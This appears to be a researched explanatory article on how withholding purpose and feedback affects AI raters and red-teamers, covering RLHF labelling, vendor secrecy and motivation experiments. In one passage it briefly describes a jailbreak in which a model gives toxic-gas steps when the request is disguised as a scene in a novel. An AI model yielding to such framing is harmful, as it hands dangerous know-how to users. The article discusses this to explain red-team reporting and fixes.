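# How not seeing the results of their work affects AI raters and red-teamers

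## What raters and red-teamers do, and what they are not told

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay raters to judge what the models write and red-teamers to look for ways to make them misbehave. A rater reads two or more answers to the same question and records which is best, or scores one answer against written criteria. A red-teamer tries to get a model to do something it should refuse or avoid, so that the developer can record and fix the flaw. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

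The same workforce often does both jobs. In the system card it published alongside its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks it gives to workers from data platforms. Many people in this trade know little about where their work goes. They may not know which company wants it or why, whether their answers were good, or whether anything changed as a result. If that ignorance makes them less careful, it also harms the models that developers train on their judgments.

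### From a rater's screen to a trained model

A preference label records which answer a rater liked better. Engineers use these labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

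*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes what raters do on an OpenAI project with hundreds of contractors. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a prompt that a real ChatGPT user wrote, without the username. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Contractors are supposed to favor answers that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and to mark down flattery.

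A common five-point scale for comparing two answers to a prompt, A and B, lets the rater choose A much better, A better, a tie, B better or B much better. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training the reward model, Anthropic, like other developers, reduced each rating to which answer was better. A rater who agonizes over "better" and "much better" may therefore be making a distinction that training will ignore.

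The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. During training, an algorithm changes the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. If A leads by one point and the rater picks A, the penalty is about 0.31, and the algorithm pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is about 1.31, and the algorithm pushes the scores closer together, nearly three times as strongly. The calculation is the same whether the rater chose B after ten minutes of reading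 or clicked at random.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point. One rater's verdict on A and B therefore has some small influence on answers to questions that the rater never saw, but it is mixed with every other rater's verdicts, and a developer would struggle to isolate its effect.

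Sometimes a rater's work has no effect on the final model. Lambert describes a smaller data contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The first batches are mostly for calibration, and engineers expect to throw away a larger share of them. By week four or five, they hope to see the model improve. Labels also become less useful over time, because they work best when the answers being rated come from the current family of models. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

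### From an attack to a fix

A red-team finding is easier to follow. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas but gives the steps when the request is disguised as a scene in a novel. The red-teamer saves the conversation, notes the model version and submits a report. Someone at the developer or the vendor tries to reproduce the failure, checks whether anyone has already reported it and judges how serious it is. The developer might then write training examples in which the model declines the disguised request, or adjust a classifier (a separate program that screens prompts and answers). Or it might leave the flaw alone, for instance because the obvious fix would make the model refuse harmless fiction. A careful team repeats the attack after any change.

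Red-teamers' findings can affect a developer's decisions without leading to a fix in the model. Anthropic has outside evaluators test several versions of a model, some with the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and some without, and uses their input in its risk assessments and launch decisions. For chemical and biological weapons, panels of experts and non-experts probe the model and score how much help it would give. OpenAI also invited a team of outside experts to probe GPT-4. A developer can respond to findings by limiting who gets access as well as by changing the model. A red-teamer may also report a flaw in an intermediate version that later training removes for unrelated reasons.

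### The work in 2026

AI laboratories usually hire raters and red-teamers through vendors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among them, with specialist rates reaching $150 an hour or more. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Sama, which once worked for both companies, is liquidating and blames lawsuits.

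These companies have also changed the kind of person they look for. Dzieza (2026), in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, traces the change to disappointment with simple grading, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies wanted to create comparable tests for other fields, so they began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. Vendors now advertise for lawyers, chefs, teachers and wildlife scientists. Journalists do this work too. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares the job to editing, because it consists of judging whether text is clear and accurate.

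These experts write their standard as a rubric, a checklist of criteria for judging an answer. According to Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the usual way to turn a rubric into a training reward is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight, and add the results. With three yes-or-no criteria weighted 5, 3 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and last earns 6. Lambert prints a rubric for a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts. It labels listing exactly five a "hard rule" and clear organization only a "principle".

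Rubric-making has been split into separate jobs. Among the workers Dzieza interviewed, some write rubrics, some grade them, some apply them to a chatbot's answers, and some write the "golden output", the ideal answer that a rubric describes. Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for prompts their models cannot yet handle, so workers must also invent "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. This takes similar skill to red-teaming, but red-teamers look for things the model shouldn't do rather than things it can't.

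Models have also taken over part of the judging. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of the idea, a language model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but introduce systematic biases into the model trained on them. Frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research supports sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. If that becomes the norm, each human judgment will probably matter more. If a person makes a mistake in a rubric, for example, it can affect every answer that a model later scores against it.

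### Four kinds of missing information

"Not seeing the results" can mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Kind of information | What the worker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose information | Why the developer wants the work and whom it helps | "We want the chatbot to stop flattering people in distress." |
| Use information | Which model, rule or decision the labels or findings will feed | "These labels will train the reward model for our next release." |
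| Error feedback | Whether the worker's own labels or findings were right or useful | "The answer you preferred contains an invented citation." |
| Outcome feedback | What someone did with the work | "Your attack also worked on a second model, and we have blocked it." |

A program can supply one of these kinds of information and withhold another. The contractors on Project Lily know that they are rating ChatGPT, so they have at least some use information. Yet on OpenAI projects where contractors check other contractors' work, reviewers who suspect someone of using AI are under written instructions not to tell that person why. A vendor could do the reverse by mixing in tasks with known answers and showing workers their scores every evening, but never telling them who the client is.

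Some kinds of feedback are also harder to provide than others. Error feedback is easier to give on a red-teamer's attack, which can be tried again to see whether it works, than on a preference label, which often has no such test. The preferred answer need only be better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong. "Error" may then mean little more than disagreement with other raters or with a supervisor. Workers notice the vagueness. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists "unclear evaluation metrics" under workers' lack of control over their work. Outcome feedback on a single label is even harder to provide, for the reasons given above, though a vendor could tell a whole team what effect its batch had.

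Studies often vary several of these kinds of information at once, which makes their results harder to interpret. For example, an experimenter might tell half the raters, "Your labels will train the filter that keeps self-harm advice away from children." This tells them both the purpose of the work and how their labels will be used. If those raters take more care, the experimenter can't tell whether the purpose or the use made the difference, or whether any friendly message would have worked as well. Comparisons between real programs are even harder to interpret, because the people who hear what became of their findings may also be better paid, or may have volunteered because they already cared about the problem.

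### Secrecy as workers describe it

Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Their projects have code names, and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to repeat it, even to colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in some field to improve a top laboratory's models. Workers are so anxious about breaking these rules that they disguise even the code names in public forums, where a project called Raven becomes "Poe".

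Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Many clips included someone saying "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he assumed he was helping a model to converse more naturally, but he had no way of knowing. Some workers accept a project without knowing what the task will be. According to a lawsuit from December 2025, one man accepted a Mercor project and only then found that it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts.

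Projects begin and end with little explanation. Lindsay, an illustrator, was one of about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of the year. In early November it announced that the project was ending because of "scope changes", then invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16. People dropped from DataAnnotation, Surge's platform, often find out when they log in and see an empty dashboard. One man who had been training voice models wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped, and realized he would never find out. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay that Longreads (2026) excerpted, counted seven projects on four platforms that had hired and dismissed her between February and April 2026.

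Workers who aren't told what their work is for don't necessarily stop caring about it. Katya, a former freelance journalist and one of the main subjects of Dzieza's reporting, joined a Mercor project writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Nobody told her whose model it was or what the project was for, but she enjoyed the work. The pay was very good, she had fun playing with the models, and "it was like having a real job". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. Her next assignment was, by her account, no more secretive, but it was far more stressful because tasks arrived in unpredictable bursts and hundreds of people raced to claim them.

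Katya is only one person, and enjoying a job doesn't prove that she did it accurately. But her case shows that someone can be engaged without being told the work's purpose or use when the task is interesting and the pay is good. Cox found people who felt very differently. One contractor, who had lost a job for using AI on OpenAI work, described feeling "no joy in the work" and no sense of contributing to society. Another, who had rated answers for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were also rating. That doubt is partly about outcomes. But this person also felt guilty about the work and wanted to sabotage the models, and better feedback might not have changed that.

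### The reasons companies give

The rule against telling contractors why they are suspected of cheating has the clearest justification. The stated reason is that people can hide their use of AI more easily once they know what reviewers look for. This is sensible, but the rule also prevents an honest worker under suspicion from learning what looked wrong.

Sudden cancellations stem instead from how laboratories buy data. A laboratory typically orders a batch, pauses the project to see what the data does to its model, and then asks for more, asks for something else or goes to another vendor. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that laboratories keep vendors in the dark, "so we inevitably keep the contributors in the dark". Mercor's spokesperson said that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and attributed many complaints to workers expecting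 something like a full-time job. Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give "as much notice as possible". On this account, workers often hear nothing because the vendor has nothing to pass on, rather than because of a policy toward them.

Competition probably explains why client names are hidden. Instructions to raters reveal what a laboratory thinks its model does badly, which a rival would like to know. Privacy is another consideration when the prompts come from real users. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, sees the secrecy as a source of "pricing power" for the laboratories, because workers who can't say what they have done can't use their experience to ask for more money.

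None of these reasons accounts for everything that workers are not told. A confidentiality agreement limits what workers may repeat, and a company could tell them much more under the same agreement. A company with ten thousand contractors on a project may reasonably doubt that they would all keep a secret. That is a good reason to withhold a client's name or product plans, but a much weaker reason not to tell a rater that yesterday's labels were wrong.

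## How knowing the purpose affects effort

Secrecy does AI companies little harm if people work just as carefully without knowing what their work is for. Researchers can test whether they do by giving everyone the same task and pay and varying only what they are told about the task. The people in these experiments were students, fundraisers and online workers doing small jobs, so the results can't be applied directly to someone comparing chatbot answers.

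### Work that nobody looks at

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 104 MIT students to find ten pairs of adjacent s's on sheets of random letters. Students earned 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after that, and they chose when to stop. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. Others left their names off, and the experimenter put their sheets on a tall stack without looking at them. For the rest, the experimenter shredded each finished sheet immediately.

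Students whose work the experimenter acknowledged completed 9.03 sheets on average. Those whose work the experimenter ignored completed 6.77, and those who watched their work being shredded completed 6.34. Nearly half of the acknowledged students continued until the pay reached zero. The difference between the ignored and shredded groups was small enough to be due to chance. This surprised the researchers, because shredding someone's work in front of them seems much ruder than putting it on a pile.

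Students who cared only about money should have handed in more sheets when their work was ignored or shredded, because nobody was checking it and they could have been paid for unfinished sheets. Ariely and colleagues later checked the sheets from the acknowledged and ignored groups and found no cheating. They couldn't check the shredded ones.

None of the students learned what the letter-searching was for. Ariely and colleagues call work meaningful if somebody recognizes it or if it has some point, and this experiment varied only the recognition. The acknowledged students saw that someone had looked at their work, but weren't told whether their answers were right. A rater who submits a judgment to a dashboard and just gets the next task is in much the same position as the students whose sheets went onto the tall stack.

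In a second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built Lego figures for pay, earning $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that. Half of them saw their finished figures accumulate on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average, and the second built 7.2.

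When the figures accumulated, fast students built many more than slow ones, and the correlation between speed and output was 0.84. When the experimenter dismantled the figures, the correlation was only 0.25. Practice explains part of this, because people get faster as they build more, but the difference remained when Ariely and colleagues measured speed on the first figure alone. If raters respond in the same way, work that seems pointless would reduce output most among a company's quickest raters.

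### Tumor cells and "objects of interest"

The number of sheets or figures people complete shows how long they will work, but a company that buys preference labels also needs to know how carefully they work. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) measured both. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, without telling them they were in an experiment. The workers had to click on the center of every cell in medical images, each of which had 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9, and so on down to a minimum of 2 cents, so a worker who completed five images earned 40 cents for about 25 minutes of work.

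Chandler and Kapelner told some workers that they would be helping researchers identify tumor cells, and thanked them for it. These workers heard words such as "tumor" and "cells" 16 times before they labeled anything. A second group heard the same instructions, but about "objects of interest", with no reason given and no thanks. A third group heard the second group's instructions and was also told that their labels would not be saved. They had to acknowledge this in a quiz before starting and saw it again after finishing an image.

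| | Told the work helps cancer research | Told nothing | Told the work will be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Workers' rating of how meaningful the task was (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

The accuracy figures in the table give every worker equal weight, whereas Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis gives every image equal weight, so workers who labeled more images have more influence. It also adjusts for country. In that analysis, workers who knew the purpose were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than workers who were told nothing. The margin of error is a little over three points either way, so a modest improvement is possible. Workers who expected their labels to be discarded were 7.2 points less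 accurate than those who were told nothing, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

That 7.2-point loss is about twice the gap in the table. The most likely reason is that accuracy fell most among people who labeled many images knowing that nobody would keep the results.

Knowing the purpose had a much clearer effect on quantity. The share of workers who labeled five or more images rose by 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. Expecting the work to be discarded did not significantly reduce that share. Shredding had similarly made little difference to students whose work the experimenter was already ignoring.

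More labels aren't always better, though. Accuracy was about 14 points lower once a worker had completed more than ten images. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who labeled the most worked too fast or too carelessly. If a message about cancer research encourages such people to stay longer, the extra labels may be less accurate.

Knowing the purpose raised accuracy by 3.9 points among Americans, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and appeared to lower it by 3.1 points among Indians, which could easily be chance. These results are weak evidence that knowing the purpose makes anyone more careful, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does.

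### Lost meaning or lost monitoring

Raters under ordinary secrecy are like the workers who were told nothing about the purpose of their task. Some of their labels may be thrown away, as Lambert describes, but they can't react to that if nobody tells them. The best estimate of the effect of secrecy is therefore the difference between the workers who were told nothing and those who were told about cancer research. The 7.2-point drop measures the effect of a harsher condition, in which workers were told their labels would be discarded.

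Some workers who were told nothing about the purpose of their task guessed at one. One wrote afterwards, "I assumed the 'objects' were cells", and another suggested using Mechanical Turk for pathology. Ernest, the audio annotator in Dzieza's reporting, made a similar guess about his clips. Chandler and Kapelner think such guesses narrowed the differences between their groups, and that the true effect of meaning is therefore larger than the one they measured.

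The discard group is harder to interpret because nobody can check labels that aren't saved. These workers may have been careless because the job felt pointless, or because they could get away with it. Chandler and Kapelner acknowledge that people who expect no checks have no incentive to mark points carefully.

The answers to Chandler and Kapelner's follow-up questions support the second explanation. The discard group rated the task's meaningfulness at 3.44 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.54 from workers who were told nothing. Chandler and Kapelner concede that the discard message may not have had the effect they wanted. If it didn't make the work feel less meaningful, a loss of meaning is a poor explanation for the drop in accuracy. However, the ratings come only from people who finished and stayed for the survey, and those most put off by the message had probably left.

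The wording of the message is another complication. After an image, workers read that none of their points would be saved "because we are testing our system". This gave them some purpose, but one for which accuracy hardly matters, since a stray click tests a website as well as a precise one. A sensible person could have believed the message, been happy to help and still clicked carelessly.

Differences in how many workers quit also make these results harder to interpret. The share of workers who completed an image was about four percentage points lower in the discard group than in the group that was told nothing. Chandler and Kapelner presume that the quitters would have been the least accurate, in which case the real loss was greater than 7.2 points. But if the quitters were conscientious people who saw no sense in labeling images that would be discarded, the real loss could be smaller.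 Similarly, more of the workers who were told about cancer research stayed, and if the additional people were less careful than average, they could hide an improvement among the rest.

Researchers can avoid the confound by changing the meaning of a job while telling everyone that their work will be kept. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014) came close to this in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*. They hired 413 students in Hangzhou, China, to type survey answers into a database for two hours, for 50 yuan (about $8). Half the students heard that researchers needed the data as soon as possible. The other half heard that someone had already entered the data and that one researcher insisted on a second round of entry. The assistant who told them this acted as though the exercise made no sense.

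All the students heard that their entries would go straight into the database the researchers used, and that they should enter them correctly. The two halves therefore had more similar reasons to expect someone to check their work than the groups of tumor-cell workers did, although students who thought nobody would use the data may also have thought nobody would look at it.

Kosfeld and colleagues also varied the rewards. Some students got only the fixed payment, while others also got a piece rate of one yuan for each completed survey. In other sessions, the assistant promised to give a smiley button, in front of everyone, to whoever entered the most. The table gives the average number of survey questions each student entered.

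| | Fixed payment only | With a piece rate | With a chance of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard that researchers needed the data | 1,844 | 1,941 | 1,853 |
| Heard that it was a pointless repeat | 1,598 | 1,736 | 1,889 |

With only a fixed payment, students who thought the data mattered entered 15.4% more of it than students who thought the job was pointless. Among the students who thought it was pointless, the piece rate raised output by 8.6% and the button by 18.2%. The piece rate seemed to raise output in both groups, though the 5% gain among students who thought the data mattered was not significant on its own. The button had almost no effect on those students.

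Kosfeld and colleagues infer that meaning and recognition both appeal to people's wish to look good to themselves or others, so someone who has one gains little from the other. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the button was also a contest prize, and someone had to count each student's entries to award it. Its effect could come partly from rivalry or from students knowing that someone was counting.

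For AI companies, the main limitation is that the students made few mistakes. Two-thirds of them had error rates below 1%, and Kosfeld and colleagues found no systematic difference in mistakes between the groups. Copying answers from paper to screen doesn't leave much room for careless judgment. The experiment also had no group that was told nothing about the work's purpose. The person in charge actively discouraged students in the "pointless" half, so the 15.4% difference probably overstates the effect of silence alone.

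Results on quality are mixed. Earlier studies had found that higher pay generally makes online workers more willing to accept a task or quicker to finish it. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) reported that presenting a task as a way of helping others improved quality where higher pay had not. This conflicts with the overall result for tumor cells but fits the result among the Americans.

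A larger experiment varied goodwill and monitoring separately. In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) hired 3,907 Mechanical Turk workers to enter information on five interior designers' websites. The workers could then earn bonuses by phoning the designers, with 10 cents for leaving a voicemail and 25 cents for completing a survey. The researchers actually owned the websites and phone numbers, and nobody answered the calls, so they could see which workers had skipped a form or invented a call.

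Some workers read a message about the employer's ethical values, some read one about its social and environmental values, and some read neither. Half of each group also read a warning that the employer would review a random 5% of jobs. Among workers who read no message and no warning, 10.7% claimed at least one false bonus. The rate was 7.6% with the ethics message alone, 8.7% with the social and environmental message alone, and 6.9% with the warning alone. Adding a message to the warning made little further difference, with a rate of 7.3% for the ethics message and 6.0% for the social and environmental one.

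The results for skipped websites are less clear. About 22% of workers who read no message or warning skipped at least one. The warning by itself made a statistically clear difference only after Burbano and Chiles excluded the tenth of workers who had spent the least time on the page that carried it. Excluding people this way is risky because a message can affect how long someone spends reading it.

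A statement about an employer's values doesn't tell workers why anyone wants the forms filled in, so it isn't purpose information. But the experiment shows that the prospect of checks can change behavior about as much as an appeal to shared values. Lost monitoring is therefore a serious explanation for the inaccurate tumor labels. The result also suggests that purpose information might have less effect on raters who already expect reviewers and check items than on people who think nobody is watching.

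### Meeting the people who benefit

The largest effects come from having workers meet someone their work has helped. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) studied 39 callers who asked a university's former students for donations. Some of the money paid for scholarships, but the callers did not normally meet the students who received them. Seventeen callers spent five minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student and another five asking him questions in person. Twelve read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten carried on as usual.

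Grant and colleagues compared one week of calls before the sessions with one week a month afterwards. Callers who had met the student increased their time on the phone from 108 minutes to 261 (142%) and the donations they raised from $186 to $503 (171%). Phone time hardly changed for callers who had only read the letter, from 143 minutes to 147.

The student described what the scholarships had done for him, but not how well any particular caller was doing. The callers therefore got purpose information and a little outcome feedback about the team's work, but no error feedback. That is encouraging for AI companies, because a single rater's effect on a model is hard to trace. However, the letter contained most of the same information and had no measurable effect on its own, so something about meeting the student mattered more than the facts he gave.

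These results are weak evidence that increases this large would occur elsewhere. The groups were tiny, and the before-and-after comparison of phone time for the letter readers covers only eight people. Phone time also rose by almost half among callers who had no session, though the rise wasn't statistically significant in so small a group. Grant and colleagues also assigned people by work schedule. Callers met the student if they were working while he was in the building, so other differences between shifts could have affected the result.

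Grant and colleagues followed up in the laboratory with 30 undergraduates, who edited a student's job application letters for as long as they liked, up to 45 minutes. Everyone read that the letters belonged to "Eric", saw his photograph and learned that he was struggling to pay his rent. Half of them had also chatted with him for about four minutes beforehand, on topics such as courses, sports and the weather. Those who had met him edited for an average of 31 minutes, compared with 24 for the others. So even when everyone had the same information about the purpose, brief contact made people persist longer. The researchers measured only time, so it is unknown whether the extra editing improved the letters.

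Another experiment, with 122 undergraduates, left out the conversation. Eric stood silently at the door without smiling, then went away. Grant and colleagues also varied his reason for wanting a job. Some participants read that he needed money to stay in school, and others that he wanted extra spending money. The effect of seeing him depended on how much their work mattered to him. So a vendor might expect little benefit from introducing raters to a user whose main complaint is that the chatbot uses too many bullet points.

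Later work by Adam Grant suggests that reading about the importance of a job can be enough to improve performance after all. One of the three field experiments in *The significance of task significance* (2008) again involved fundraising callers. Those who received a message about the importance of their work improved on their earlier performance and did better than two comparison groups. According to a description relayed by Pink in *Is purpose really an effective motivator?*, some callers read stories by people who had received scholarships, while others read colleagues' accounts of how the job had benefited them, for example through money and new skills. In another of the experiments, lifeguards who learned about the significance of their job became more dedicated to it.

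It isn't clear why written stories worked in 2008 when a letter had failed in 2007. The letter group may have been too small for the study to detect anything but a very large effect. The stories may also have been better than the letter, or hearing about several beneficiaries may persuade people more than hearing about just one.

Reviews of the wider literature don't resolve this. Grant and colleagues cite meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that link motivation to how much a job affects other people's lives. They also quote Dodd and Ganster's 1996 judgment that this characteristic had "seldom emerged" as a strong predictor of outcomes. Much of the older research compares people in different jobs. Hard workers may choose jobs that help others, in which case a correlation between helpful jobs and hard work would reveal little about the effect of telling existing workers why their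 work matters.

### When a good cause backfires

Telling workers their employer does good can make them behave worse. List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties after the employer introduced a charitable cause. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good tend to allow themselves something bad.

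Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the research, in which workers transcribed images on Mechanical Turk. They received part of their pay in advance, which made cheating tempting because they could take the money and leave, or report a legible image as unreadable. Some read that the company would donate to UNICEF's education programs. In a second experiment, List and Momeni cut wages and gave the savings to the charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when they redirected 29%. The donation may have made workers feel licensed to cheat, but they may also have resented the lower pay.

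The wording of the message seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier working paper, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018), Burbano and Chiles point out that the main effect in List and Momeni's 2017 draft was statistically significant only when the company said it was donating "on behalf of all workers" on the project. This fits moral licensing, because the phrase gives workers credit for a good deed before they have done anything. This dependence on wording also makes the result a poor guide to the effect of the messages companies usually send about their charitable work.

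Burbano and Chiles found the opposite. They asked workers to make five phone calls for market research, and those who read about the employer's social responsibility lied about an average of 0.65 fewer calls. A signed honor code reduced the number by 0.54. Neither changed how often people claimed bonuses they hadn't earned. Workers who said they volunteered for charities were more likely to misbehave, which was the one hint of licensing. In *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, Burbano (2019) also found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others.

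Workers' suspicion of the employer's motives could explain some of the disagreement. Chicago Booth reports an experiment by Cassar and Meier in which 3,000 temporary workers wrote advertising slogans. 61% completed a second set when no donation was offered, compared with 52% when the company offered to give money to Doctors Without Borders. The share fell further when the donation was conditional on the extra slogans. Meier advises that people must believe a company's charity is genuine, and a conditional donation looks a lot like a way to get more work from them.

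Moral licensing is probably a smaller danger when workers are told the purpose of their work than when they are told about a donation to charity. Transcribing images carelessly doesn't reduce the donation to UNICEF, but a rater who knows that the labels will teach a chatbot how to respond to suicidal teenagers can see that careless labels might hurt those teenagers. The danger would be greater if a company praised people merely for joining a project that makes AI safer, because someone who feels virtuous for having signed up may not feel much need to read both answers.

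### From short tasks to rating

Most of these jobs lasted between a few minutes and two hours, whereas raters may work on a project for weeks or months. Chandler and Kapelner warn that their results don't easily extend to longer employment. The fundraiser results are the best evidence that an effect can last a month, but raters may face pauses, cancellations and a pay cut in that time. Under those conditions, the effect of an inspiring message at the start could wear off, or the message could begin to sound insincere.

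The tasks were also much simpler. Marking a cell only requires clicking near its center, while someone comparing two long answers may have to check a calculation, look up a citation and decide whether a friendly tone makes up for a missing detail. Because raters have more ways to skimp, and skimping may go unnoticed, knowing the purpose could affect accuracy more in rating than in data entry, where the students made almost no mistakes. But a highly paid specialist has a stronger financial reason to be careful than someone earning a few cents an image, so knowing the purpose may make less difference.

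Persistence is more obviously useful in red-teaming than in rating. A person who tries thirty ways to disguise a forbidden request is more likely to find one that works than a person who gives up after ten. A rater who completes more comparisons in a day may only be reading each one less carefully. The findings on quantity, which are the stronger ones, are therefore more relevant to red-teamers. However, the tasks in the experiments required little inventiveness, and a red-teamer with poor ideas won't find many flaws by persisting.

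The purpose itself also matters. Almost everyone approves of cancer research and scholarships, but people disagree about AI, and some raters worry that they are training their own replacements. Hearing more about the purpose would probably not have motivated the contractor in Cox's reporting who wanted to sabotage the models. If Chandler and Kapelner had told workers that labeling the cells would help an unpopular company automate pathologists' jobs, the purpose group might have come last.

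Telling people the purpose of a job before they take it can also change who takes it. Chicago Booth describes a study in which Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data company and hired 170 part-time workers in 12 US cities to count things such as potholes in street photographs. When they told people who inquired that the work would benefit underprivileged children, 26% more were interested, nearly as large an increase as they got by offering $15 an hour instead of $11. The people who joined after hearing this also worked faster and for longer. But people attracted by a good cause may be better workers anyway, so a company that explained the same purpose to its existing raters couldn't count on the same gain.

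Knowing a task's purpose can help raters understand what they are supposed to judge. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers who label text. Many said subjective ratings confused them, and when asked what else they wanted to know about such questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question. Half wanted more context, and 34.9% wanted to know which platform would use the labels. Nearly a third said that difficulty understanding a task affected how much effort they put into it.

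The purpose of the task may determine which of two chatbot answers is better, though it doesn't change where the center of a tumor cell is. A blunt list of drug interactions could be ideal for a pharmacist but frightening for a patient, and even a diligent rater has to guess if they don't know which of them will read it.

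## How knowing the use changes the answers

When diligent raters guess wrong about what the labels are for, their errors are harder to detect than those of careless raters. Raters who click at random make scattered mistakes, many of which cancel out when several people label the same item. But if careful raters all misread a question the same way, they agree with one another, so their labels look reliable.

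Suppose a developer doesn't want its chatbot to give personal medical advice. It could ask raters whether a response contains such advice and count every "yes" as a violation, or it could show them the rule and ask whether the response breaks it. Both questions seem to ask for the same thing, but only the second shows raters how the developer will use their answers.

### Describing something or judging it

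In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk both kinds of question. They invented a dress code for offices and schools, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each prohibited three things. A dog broke the building's rules, for example, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

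For each policy, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people in each group label every one. The first group never saw the policy. They answered questions about three features, such as whether the dog was large, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any of them as a violation. The second group read the policy, decided whether the dog broke it, and then marked which of the three features justified their decision.

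The two methods should logically give the same results, but the first method produced more violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people often disagreed about, the groups differed significantly on 63%.

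People who had read the policy were also less likely to say a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. Someone deciding whether a dog could live in the building was apparently more reluctant to call it large. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. The researchers found no significant change when they asked about compliance instead of violation, or when they reversed the order of the questions. The groups weren't strictly randomized, because the jobs were released in successive batches, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for workers' demographics.

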